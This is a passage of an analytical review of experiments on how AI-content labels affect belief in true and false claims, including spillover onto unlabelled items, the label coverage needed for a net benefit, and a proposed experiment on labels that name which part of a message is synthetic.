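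Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27, and "false", which mentioned independent fact-checkers, by 0.23. A drop of 0.14 would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. The difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance, so a label about how a message was made may have had much of the effect of a fact-check.

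The second experiment combined the two approaches. A label stating that AI had generated the picture and that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect in either experiment. The two statements didn't reinforce each other and, if anything, each lowered belief slightly less when the other was present.

Participants also rated how much their label had helped them understand whether the content was true or false. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" scored lowest. In the second, it scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the label warning that the picture could mislead people. At least some people evidently took "AI-generated" as a judgement about whether the content was true, although the label doesn't give one.

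The verdict was correct for these posts because every claim was misleading. The experiments therefore cover only one of the four kinds of post, and a label that made people reject everything would have looked successful. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on AI content that isn't misleading.

### True claims with AI pictures

The survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* covered all four kinds of post. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU answered yes or no to whether they believed the claim in each of 24 posts, six of each kind. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture. In a third group, two of every six real photographs wrongly carried the label, and two of every six AI pictures lacked it.

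The researchers considered three competing predictions. Labels might prompt people to think harder about every claim, or only about claims with a labelled picture, and either should improve their judgements. Or people might judge posts by the label, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true. The results best fitted the third prediction.

The published percentages cover only the false claims with AI pictures, but the statistical model's coefficients give estimates for all four kinds of post. The table shows how often a typical participant would believe a typical post of each kind. Rounding in the coefficients could shift each figure by a percentage point or two.

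| Claim and picture | No labels | Every AI picture labelled | A third of pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, AI picture | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, AI picture | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, real photograph | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| False claim, real photograph | 28% | 32% | 31% |

Correct labels cut belief in true claims with AI pictures by about eight percentage points, and in false ones by about four or five. Belief in true and false claims started at very different levels, so odds are a fairer comparison. The odds that someone believed a claim fell by roughly 30% whether it was true or false.

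The researchers tested the group without labels against the other two combined. Both falls were statistically significant, and so was the rise in belief for false claims with real photographs. That rise is a spillover onto items without a label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) also found this spillover on a small scale in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. The difference for true claims with real photographs was not statistically significant.

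Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them). The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is better evidence that labels didn't help than that they did harm. Labels didn't change how confident people felt in their answers.

These participants were unusually suspicious. The instructions described the task as identifying posts with false claims, and even without labels a typical participant believed fewer than half of the true posts. Ordinary readers might start out believing more, so a label could reduce their belief by more, or they might pay less attention to the label. The researchers also couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. That makes the posts less natural, but it can't explain the differences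 between groups, because every group saw the same posts.

Before the survey, the researchers held five online focus groups with 18 people in total. Many liked the idea of labels because, as one put it, "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Half said that a label would make them view the content more negatively. In the survey, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

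### A label that raised belief in false posts

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that a label can do more harm than reducing the credibility of all messages equally. They asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight short science posts, four true and four false, on a five-point scale. GPT-4 had written all the posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice above it that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

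The notice lowered readers' credibility ratings for true posts by 0.21 points and raised those for false posts by about 0.71. Without the notice, readers rated true posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they could barely tell the two apart, and rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps false posts that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts true posts that need careful explanation. They think favourable attitudes to AI in China may strengthen the boost to false posts. Among people with more negative attitudes to AI, the label did reduce belief in true posts more and, for the food posts, raised belief in false ones less. But the experiment didn't measure whether readers saw the AI as objective or cold, so this explanation remains a guess.

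A simpler possibility is that the notice made people unsure. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to select true posts rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If unsure readers moved towards the middle of the scale, they would rate the true posts lower and the false posts higher. This would explain the direction of both changes, though probably not the full size of the second.

The experiment also had no group that saw only unlabelled posts. Everyone saw a mixture, so part of the 0.71-point difference could come from people marking down false posts because they lacked the notice. Each topic had only two false posts, so a single odd one could greatly affect the result. The published estimates put the rise for false posts at about 1.05 points for the food topic, among readers with average attitudes to AI, and imply a rise nearer 0.4 for the disease topic.

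Lin and Zhang's finding about false posts also fits poorly with other research. In *Label Over Logic?*, readers fell for faulty arguments more often when the label credited a human, or a human with AI assistance. The Decoder reports that in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labelled headlines lost credibility whether they were true or false. Until someone repeats Lin and Zhang's experiment with more posts and an unlabelled group, their finding about false posts is a reason to test for the effect, but a poor basis for predicting what a label will do. The loss of credibility for true posts is better supported because several other experiments also found it.

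### When belief, sharing and persuasion come apart

A publisher could measure whether people think a message is accurate, whether they would pass it on, or whether it changes their minds. The same label can affect one of these without affecting the others.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 3,861 British adults read an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT, beside an "AI" icon. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It did not significantly change support for the policy or concern about misinformation online.

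The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. Part of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliarity with generative AI, and it may have shrunk since the survey in mid-2024. Because the experiment had no false article, it can't show whether the label made readers more discerning or just more doubtful.

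Labels made even less difference to persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. The 1,601 American participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written argument for it, and rated it again. Some were told that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no author label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average.

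Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, whereas only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI was the author. Yet the estimated difference in persuasion between the two groups was 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have changed the persuasive effect by about two points at most, a fifth of the total.

Labels may still weaken persuasion in other circumstances. The word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI, and the researchers corrected factual errors in the messages. They also chose policies on which few people had firm views. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes a similar result with misleading content. A message about trickle-down economics influenced people whether it was attributed to a human or an AI.

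Readers may still be persuaded by an argument labelled as AI-written because they can weigh its reasons themselves. With a picture or recording, they have to trust that something happened, so its origin matters more. This suggests that, in a partly synthetic message, the label "Caption written by AI" may have little effect on belief in an argument made in the caption, while "Picture generated by AI" could greatly reduce belief in a claim that depends on the picture. No experiment covered here made that comparison directly.

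Disclosing motive can matter more than disclosing authorship. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot trying to change their view on a policy. With a prominent notice that it was an AI, the chatbot shifted their views by 13.1 points, about the same as with no notice. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions, the shift was 6.3 points.

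In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief but had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. People share things they find funny or outrageous as well as things they believe. But the experiments measured what people said they would do, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement with labelled content fell, so a label may still affect a news site's audience figures.

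A label can also change what people think of the recording without changing much else. *From AI labels to trust* describes an experiment in which a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change trust or willingness to share. That outcome is close to ideal for a true message but would be worrying for a false one.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that some people rely on a deepfake even when they accept a warning that it is fake. In their first experiment, 75 people read a warning that the next video was a deepfake, then watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe. Afterwards, 52 agreed that it was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 (54%) still relied on it to conclude that the man was guilty. In a comparison group, where background noise drowned out the confession,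 only 12 of 100 people relied on the video in this way. A third experiment used a different story and an entirely AI-generated video. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on what they had seen.

Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out that some participants treated the video as part of the story the researchers were telling. Still, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also reports only a modest effect from warnings. People who correctly answer "Is this a deepfake?" may still use the video as evidence.

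The bribery video was partly synthetic. An actor had performed the scene, and software had replaced his face with another man's. The warning described the video as "doctored" but didn't identify the change. Viewers would have learned from a label reading "Face replaced using AI" that the man they saw might never have been in the bar. Naming the synthetic part of a false message might therefore make the label reduce belief in the message more, as it should.

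### Would naming the part protect a true claim?

The case for "Voice generated by AI" over "Made with AI" rests partly on the hope that it will do less harm to a true message. That argument needs all of the following to hold:

- A generic label makes people less likely to believe true claims.
- This happens because they think AI made the parts that support the claim.
- Naming the synthetic part corrects that mistake.
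- Once they understand which part is synthetic, they believe the claim again.

There is fairly good evidence that generic labels lower belief in true claims. Studies found this effect for AI pictures, Chinese science posts and headlines, and perceived accuracy also fell for the British policy article. The effects were modest, and the persuasion experiment with "expert" AI found no significant loss in perceived accuracy, so publishers can't assume that every label will lower belief.

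The reason belief falls is much less certain. Altay and Gilardi found that readers assume full automation, and that the loss disappeared when they learned that AI had only polished a journalist's work. This supports the idea that readers are making a correctable mistake. But the explanation also told them that a journalist had remained in charge, which may have reassured them more than the smaller amount of AI did. The label "Voice generated by AI" doesn't mention a journalist, so it may not reassure people in the same way.

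The loss may also be a judgement on the publisher. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust by making that use seem less legitimate. If a viewer thinks newsrooms shouldn't clone voices at all, a more precise label showing that only one voice was cloned won't restore trust, because the viewer hasn't wrongly assumed that AI made the rest of the message.

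The survey with AI pictures raises a similar difficulty. Participants were asked about the claim in the caption, but they knew that the platform's system labelled images, and the label sat on the image. In effect, the label covered only one part of the post, yet belief in true claims still fell. Participants may have wondered why an honest post would need an invented picture. Nobody asked them who had written the caption, so it isn't clear whether they doubted the claim because they thought AI had written that too.

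Nobody appears to have tested directly whether naming the AI-made part corrects the mistake. Adena and colleagues (2025) came close by varying only the photograph beside a news article, and found that labels did little to correct wrong beliefs about its origin. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that detailed notices lowered trust, which is a reason to keep the label short, though those notices did more than name the AI-made part. Readers in that experiment also checked sources more often after a one-line notice than after none, and most often after a detailed one, so some of the lost trust may have been useful caution.

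More information on a label can help when it bears on the claim. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a graded indicator of provenance helped readers separate truth from fabrication better than a yes-or-no AI label or no label. But readers were relying on what the researchers call a verified attribute of the information, and a label that only names the synthetic part doesn't show whether a claim has been verified.

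Even if people understand a precise label perfectly, it should restore belief only in claims that rest on an authentic part. In the flood clip, the footage supports the claim that the street flooded, so "Voice and caption generated by AI" ought to protect belief in that claim. The claim that the river rose two metres appears only in the voice and the caption, which are both synthetic. A careful viewer might reasonably doubt that figure more after reading the precise label than after reading "Made with AI". To protect belief in the figure, the site would have to add something else, such as "Translation checked by our newsroom" or a link to the gauge reading.

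### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would use eight versions of each of several stories like the flood, combining a real or cloned voice, real or generated footage, and a true or false claim. A journalist would write all the captions, so that only the voice and the footage vary in whether AI made them. Each participant would see one version of each story under one of three conditions: no labels, "Made with AI" on every clip that has a synthetic part, or a label naming each synthetic part. The researchers would ask separately whether participants believe a claim that rests on the footage and one that rests on the voice, and then whether they think each part is real or AI-generated.

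Researchers should add one more clip, in which the voice and the footage of the flooded street are real and AI made only the background music. Some people would see it without a label and others with the label "Music generated by AI". The music has no bearing on whether the street flooded. If the label lowers belief in the flood even among people who correctly answer that the voice and footage are real, they are penalising the use of AI as such, and specifying which part AI made can't prevent that.

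The number of people needed depends on how much protection the researchers want to be able to detect. In the survey with AI pictures, the generic label took belief in true claims from about 45% to 37%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two labels, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who believe the claim under each label. If the part-naming label restored belief completely, from 37% to 45%, about 590 people per label would be enough. If it restored only half the loss, reaching 41%, the test would need about 2,330. These figures assume one judgement per person for each comparison, so using several stories would reduce them. Most of the experiments above would have been too small to find the half-sized effect from single judgements.

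How to interpret a rise in belief in true claims depends on what happens to belief in false ones. Suppose that replacing "Made with AI" with a label that names the AI-made part raises belief in true claims from 37% to 43% and belief in false claims from 12% to 18%. Both rise by six percentage points, but sensitivity falls from 0.84 to 0.74. The more precise label would have made people more trusting and slightly less able to tell true claims from false ones. A publisher that tested only true claims would miss the drop in sensitivity and count the label as a success.

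## Measuring what the label does to items that carry none

A label on the flood clip can also make the next clip in the feed, if unlabelled, seem more like a real recording. Measuring this effect requires a comparison with people who saw no labels at all. Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts within one feed isn't enough, because the gap between them looks the same whether the labels lowered belief in the labelled posts or raised it in the unlabelled ones.

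### Fact-check warnings and the headlines without them

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this problem with warnings from fact-checkers. A headline without a warning may be unchecked or may have passed a check. Being unchecked is neutral and passing counts in the headline's favour, so a reader who can't tell which applies should believe the headline slightly more. The researchers' mathematical model gives this result whatever the reader assumes about how often fact-checkers check headlines and make mistakes.

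In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried a warning that Facebook had used, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered accuracy ratings of the headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised ratings of the other headlines by 0.011. The increase did not differ significantly between true and false headlines.

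The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp, which was harder to miss. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content on social media, said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and another saw both that stamp and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
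|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When people saw only "FALSE" stamps, the unstamped false headlines gained 6.4 percentage points, nearly half of the 13.7 points that the stamped ones lost. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the gain.

The reason is the share of unstamped headlines that were false. With "FALSE" stamps only, 20 headlines had no stamp and four of them (20%) were false. With both stamps, eight had no stamp and four of them (50%) were false. That was the same share as in the whole set, so a missing stamp gave no reason to believe or doubt a headline.

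A missing stamp gave no reason for doubt, but people reacted as if it did. Those who saw stamps on some headlines were less willing to share the unstamped ones than people who saw no stamps at all, whether the headlines were true or false. The remedy therefore puts true stories that nobody has checked yet at a disadvantage.

Pennycook and colleagues also asked participants what a missing stamp meant. Among those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headline, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps. This supports the explanation, though the question was a little unfair. The instructions had said that unstamped headlines were either unchecked or found to be true, but the only ready-made answers were "unchecked" and "verified". Only 6.3% of the group with "FALSE" stamps wrote in the accurate answer, that it could be either.

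### AI labels on some images but not others

An AI label describes how an item was made, so people might take a missing label as a sign that the item is authentic, rather than that it is true. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on manipulated media would create an "implied un-manipulated effect".

Two studies have since found something similar. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants. Labelling only some of the AI-generated media made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the claims were true. Partial labelling could therefore reduce belief in a true story illustrated with a labelled AI image while making an unlabelled fake seem more authentic.

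Pawelczyk and colleagues provide data for estimating how serious this might be. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with pictures that someone had generated or altered, nearly all clearly with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two saw a label, headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six synthetic pictures, chosen at random for each person. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

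| What the researchers measured | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label, on the pictures that carried it | −0.091 |
| "Misleading" label, on the pictures that carried it | −0.093 |
| Seeing labels elsewhere, on all unlabelled pictures | +0.019 |
| Seeing labels elsewhere, on authentic pictures only | +0.024 |
| Seeing labels elsewhere, on synthetic pictures only | +0.011 (not significant) |

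The rise of 0.019 has a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.031, so it is probably real but could be very small. The rises in the last two rows differ by about 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that labels raise trust in authentic pictures but leave trust in unlabelled fakes unchanged.

The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Its planners had calculated that 441 to 525 people would be enough to detect an effect of 15 percentage points. They recruited more, but the rise was only about an eighth of that size. With one rating per person, a study would need around 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.011. Collecting several ratings from each person reduces that number, but probably not to the 292 or so in each of this experiment's groups.

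Pawelczyk and colleagues also leave unclear which ratings the 0.019 covers, because they define exposure to labels in two ways. In describing their method, they count everyone who saw at least one label at any point in the survey, but in their results and list of variables, they count only ratings that people gave after seeing a label.

The posts appeared in random order, so on average a quarter of the unlabelled pictures in the labelled groups came before the first label and couldn't have been affected by it. If the analysis counted those ratings as exposed, the effect of having seen a label is closer to 0.025. If it didn't, 0.019 is the right figure, but later ratings were then more likely to count as exposed, so any tendency to become more or less trusting as the survey went on could distort the result.

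The fall of 0.091 needs a smaller correction. The researchers compared ratings of labelled synthetic pictures with ratings of all unlabelled ones, and about half of the ratings in the second group came from people who had labels elsewhere in their feed. If the labels raised those people's ratings by 0.011, the comparison overstates the fall by about half that amount.

One of the six synthetic pictures was only partly synthetic. It showed the activist Greta Thunberg holding a real sign, but someone had replaced its pro-Palestinian slogan with an obscene one about Israel. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that "AI-generated" may be a misleading label for such a picture, which could have been made with ordinary photo editing. A viewer who said the event had taken place might have meant that Thunberg had held up a sign, which was true.

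Other experiments found no overall spillover, including Altay and Gilardi's experiment with labelled headlines. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, tested whether seeing labelled synthetic images made people more likely to think that later, unlabelled synthetic images were human-made. The total effect was close to zero. According to their analysis, the missing label did make the later images seem more authentic, but the earlier labels also made people more sceptical in general, which cancelled this out.

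That explanation would reconcile the studies, since the balance between the two reactions could easily differ across experiments. But separating the two usually requires assumptions about what people were thinking, so the total is safer to rely on.

Based on these studies together, labelling only some images can probably make the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. The studies don't establish whether this happens with unlabelled fakes, the case that matters most to anyone worried about deception.

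### What a missing label should tell a viewer

Some rise in trust is justified, as it was in the first section's example of 100 clips. To work out how much for any feed, let p be the share of items that are synthetic, and c the coverage, the share of those that carry a label. If nobody labels authentic items by mistake, the labelled items make up pc of the feed and the unlabelled ones 1 − pc. The synthetic items that escaped a label make up p(1 − c). The chance that an unlabelled item is synthetic is therefore:

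p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

For a feed in which 30% of items are synthetic and half of those carry a label, this is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 17.6%.

| Share of the feed that is synthetic | Coverage 10% | Coverage 50% | Coverage 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

When only 10% of synthetic items are labelled, a missing label gives the viewer almost no information about whether an item is synthetic. In the audit by Stanusch and colleagues, only three of 13 synthetic Instagram posts had a label. If that rate were typical and 30% of a feed were synthetic, a missing label should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a post is synthetic only from 30% to about 25%.

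When 90% of synthetic items are labelled, a missing label is good evidence that an item is not synthetic, so viewers who have learned to rely on the labels have good reason to believe the synthetic items that slip through. Each of those items does more damage than it would if labelling were less complete. A newsroom that labels its cloned voices consistently therefore has more reason to worry about a single omission than a careless competitor does.

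The formula also assumes that every synthetic item is equally likely to be labelled, which is rarely true when creators label their own work. Suppose a feed of 100 items contains 25 harmless synthetic items and five made to deceive. Creators label 15 of the harmless ones, and the deceivers label nothing. Coverage is 50%, and the chance that an unlabelled item is synthetic falls from 30% to 17.6%, as before. But the chance that it is deceptive rises slightly, from five in 100 to five in 85, or 5.9%. Viewers who relax because they see no label therefore underestimate the risk of being deceived, even though they are right that the item is less likely to be synthetic.

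#### Why the measured effect is smaller

In Pawelczyk's design, half the pictures were synthetic and half of those carried a label. By the formula, labelling raised the chance that an unlabelled picture was authentic from 50% to 66.7%. That rise of 16.7 percentage points is about nine times the 0.019 that the researchers measured. The first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues had the same proportions, and the measured rise was 0.011.

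This comparison is loose, partly because nobody told Pawelczyk's participants how many pictures were synthetic or how many of those had labels. Someone who started at 50% and moved up by only 1.9 points would be acting as if the labels covered about 7% of synthetic pictures. Many people seem to doubt that labels cover every AI picture. In the survey with AI pictures from the previous section, 67.3% of those who saw perfectly accurate labels said they had noticed AI images without one, though there were none. The question itself may have suggested this to them.

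Participants could also judge by the pictures themselves. Without labels, authentic photographs averaged 0.63 and synthetic pictures 0.27, so people could already tell them apart to some extent. This explains less of the shortfall than one might expect, because at 50% coverage a missing label doubles the odds that a picture is authentic, whatever the viewer believed beforehand. Doubling the odds raises 27% to about 43% and 63% to about 77%, or around 15 points in each case. Only people who were already almost certain should have moved much less.

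A rating also isn't a probability. Labelled synthetic pictures still averaged 0.18, where the formula would give zero. The question was whether the event shown had happened, and someone can accept that AI made a picture of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag and still think he held one.

The simplest explanation may be that most people never think about the missing label. In Pennycook's first experiment, 21.5% of those asked said that fact-checkers had verified the headlines that carried no warning. If a similar share of Pawelczyk's participants had made the full adjustment and everyone else none, the average rise would have been 3.6 points instead of 16.7. That rise could have been smaller still if people didn't notice the labels, or if the labels made them warier of everything.

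By the formula's standard, the missing label should have raised people's trust in unlabelled pictures by more than it did, so the small measured rise doesn't show that they trust those pictures too much. A label can still do harm on balance if it covers so few fakes that the gain in trust for unlabelled fakes outweighs the loss for labelled ones.

### How much coverage a label needs

The two effects that Pawelczyk measured give a rough answer. At coverage c, the average change in how authentic synthetic images seem is:

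−0.091 × c + 0.019 × (1 − c)

The average effect is zero when coverage, c, is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.091), or about 17%. Labelling would make synthetic images more convincing on average by 0.008 at 10% coverage, and less convincing by 0.036 at 50%.

The 17% is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the spillover runs from 0.006 to 0.031, which corresponds to thresholds from 6% to 25%. Since the calculation is about synthetic images, the 0.011 rise measured on synthetic images is arguably the better number to use, and it puts the threshold at 11%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, so there may be no threshold at all.

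Pennycook and colleagues suggest a higher threshold for fact-checks, because labels that reach fewer than a third of false headlines could increase belief in false news. The same calculation gives 26% for their first experiment and 32% for the false headlines in their second. Their bolder stamp had larger effects on both labelled and unlabelled headlines, so making an AI label more prominent wouldn't necessarily lower the coverage it needs.

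In Pawelczyk's experiment, the label lowered the ratings of convincing fakes more than those of obvious ones. The "AI-generated" label reduced the average rating of the Tyson picture from 0.389 to 0.255. The rating of a picture of British police and imams fell only from 0.108 to 0.088, because hardly anyone had believed it even without the label. Better image generators could therefore make each label more useful, and possibly also make each unlabelled fake more harmful.

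#### If the spillover changes with coverage

All these thresholds depend on the spillover staying the same whatever the coverage. No experiment with AI labels has varied only the coverage, but the formula suggests that the spillover would change with it. At low coverage a missing label means little, so people who knew the coverage would barely react to a missing label.

If viewers followed the formula exactly, there would be no threshold, and any amount of accurate labelling would lower their average belief in synthetic items. Suppose that 30% of a feed is synthetic. Without labels, these viewers would give every item a 70% chance of being authentic. If labels then covered 10% of the synthetic items, viewers would give the labelled items no chance of being authentic and each unlabelled item a 72.2% chance. Their average belief in synthetic items would fall from 70% to 65%.

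The danger is that people overestimate the coverage. If viewers of the same feed think labels cover 90% of synthetic items, they give an unlabelled item a 95.9% chance of being authentic. If labels in fact cover only 20%, the average belief that a synthetic item is authentic rises from 70% to about 77%. A platform could reduce this risk by publishing an honest estimate of its coverage and explaining that some AI content has no label because no machine-readable mark reached the platform.

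#### What to count as coverage

For this calculation, coverage is better measured by share of views than by number of posts, because only clips that people see can mislead them. A platform that labels only 10% of its synthetic clips may still label 60% of those that people watch, if it concentrates on the popular ones.

Deceptive items also need a separate calculation, because labels may reach only 5% of them even if overall coverage is 50%. With Pawelczyk's original figures, the average rating of deceptive items would rise by about 0.013, although the average for all synthetic images fell. A platform that relies on voluntary disclosure could therefore report a good overall result while making its most deceptive content slightly more convincing.

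Ratings of authentic pictures rose by 0.024. People were right to trust these pictures more, and in most feeds they probably outnumber the fakes. In a feed of 100 pictures with 30 synthetic ones and 10% coverage, the gains on authentic pictures add up to about 1.7 points, compared with a loss of about 0.3 on unlabelled fakes. How to weigh the gains against the loss is a matter of judgement, because believing one fabricated riot may do more harm than doubting several real ones. More trust in real photographs isn't always a gain either, because in the survey with AI pictures, labels increased belief in false claims that came with real photographs.

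### What a label on the voice implies about the footage

The same reasoning could apply within a single message. A viewer who sees the label "Voice generated by AI" may conclude that the flood footage is real, because the site would have labelled it if it weren't. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Pennycook, Pawelczyk and the other researchers varied labels between items, so what follows about parts of one item is inference.

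A label that marks only one part of a message as AI-made, such as the voice, gives viewers conflicting evidence about the other parts. Someone who cloned a voice may well have generated the picture too. But whoever disclosed the use of AI didn't mention the picture, which suggests that it wasn't AI-generated.

Suppose that AI made the picture in 20% of all clips, but in 50% of clips with a cloned voice. A viewer who learns only that the voice is cloned should raise their estimate of the chance that the picture is AI-made from 20% to 50%. The missing label on the picture should then lower that estimate, by an amount that depends on how reliably publishers disclose. If publishers who label a cloned voice would also label a generated picture 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to 9%, so the voice label makes the footage more credible. If they would do so only half the time, the estimate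 should fall to 33%, which is still above the original 20%, so the footage becomes less credible. The voice label leaves the footage's credibility unchanged if they would label the picture 75% of the time.

So the same four-word label can justify either more or less trust in the footage. This also makes over-extension harder to measure. If half the audience infers that the pictures are probably AI because the voice is, and the other half infers that the pictures must be real because the label mentions only the voice, average belief in the footage may hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the label had no effect on it.

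Who wrote the label affects what viewers can infer about the picture. A newsroom that knows how it made the clip would presumably mention a generated picture. A platform's detector that analyses only sound cannot flag one, so its label should leave suspicion of the picture at 50%. Viewers can't tell these cases apart if both labels read "Voice generated by AI". A platform that checks only sound should add "picture not checked".

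A dishonest publisher could exploit the inference that unlabelled parts are real. Someone who used AI to generate both the footage of a flooded street and the narrator's voice could label only the voice. The label would be accurate, and its apparent candour might make the fake footage more believable than it would be with no label. Rules that require a label to be true, but not to cover every synthetic part, would allow this.

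The "TRUE" stamps in Pennycook's experiment suggest a remedy, which is to label the authentic parts as well. A label such as "Footage: local resident. Voice: AI. Caption: AI." doesn't leave viewers to work out what an omission means. This is manageable for a newsroom describing its own clip, which has only three parts. It is harder for a whole feed, because the remedy works fully only if the platform confirms authentic items about as often as it labels synthetic ones. In a feed that is 30% synthetic, if the platform labels half of the synthetic items, confirming 5% of the authentic ones raises the chance that an unmarked item is synthetic only from 17.6% to 18.4%.

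A label that identifies some parts of a message as authentic should identify all the authentic parts. In Pennycook's experiment, true headlines without a stamp lost support once other true headlines had one. If the same thing happens within a message, people will doubt any authentic parts that the label leaves out. For example, if a site adds a cloned voice to a video of a river and labels the footage as authentic, it should also say that the sound of the river is real, or viewers may assume that the sound is artificial too.

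The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section could test this with two more groups. One would see only "Voice generated by AI" on every clip with a cloned voice, even if AI had also made the footage. The other would see a label describing every part. If the voice label raised belief in generated footage as much as in real footage, the inference would be misleading people.

To learn how each person reasoned, the publisher could finish by asking, "If AI had made the footage, would we have told you in this notice?" People who answer "yes" will probably trust the footage more than those who answer "no". If the "yes" group is large and also believes the generated footage, the publisher has found an implied authenticity effect within the message and should stop using the voice label on its own.

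## Checking that authentic material is still believed

Suppose the woman who filmed the flood also posts her original clip, with her own voice and no AI in it. People who have seen dozens of AI labels that week may doubt the clip even though nobody has called it fake, which would be general scepticism. If the mayor then says AI made the clip and keeps more support as a result, that benefit is a liar's dividend. A publisher needs to measure the two separately, because proving the mayor wrong won't win back people who already doubted the clip.

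### A real photograph mistaken for AI

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation. The picture with it was either a real agency photograph or a closely matching image generated by DALL·E, with or without a line underneath giving its source. Participants decided whether they wanted the site's newsletter before answering whether the image was AI-generated.

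| Picture | Line underneath | Said the image was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | None | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image | None | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image | "AI-generated image" and the tool's name | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a credit or label, people called the real photograph AI-generated about as often as they did the AI image, so their sensitivity to the difference was zero. With a credit on the photograph and a label on the AI image, sensitivity rose to about 0.22, which is still very low.

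Participants could answer only "yes" or "no", so about half would have said "yes" even if they were all guessing. The 47.2% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of them were suspicious of the photograph.

Participants who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was real, and they rated the site's quality lower. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about a picture drive demand for the outlet. But the researchers randomly assigned only the pictures and the lines, not what participants believed. People who already distrust news sites may be both quicker to call a photograph fake and less likely to want a newsletter, which would produce the same gap.

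The paper also reports that, compared with the photograph, the AI image raised demand by about 10 points among people who misidentified their picture and lowered it by about as much among people who got it right. This is again the gap between people who thought their picture was real and people who thought it was AI, since those who misidentified the AI image thought it was real and those who misidentified the photograph thought it was AI.

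Another analysis comes closer to showing cause and effect because it uses only the extra "yes" answers that the randomly assigned label produced. It suggests that believing the image was AI lowered ratings of the site's quality, but its estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to use. The analysis covers people who learned from a label that an AI image was AI, so the effect may be different for a site whose real photograph people wrongly suspect.

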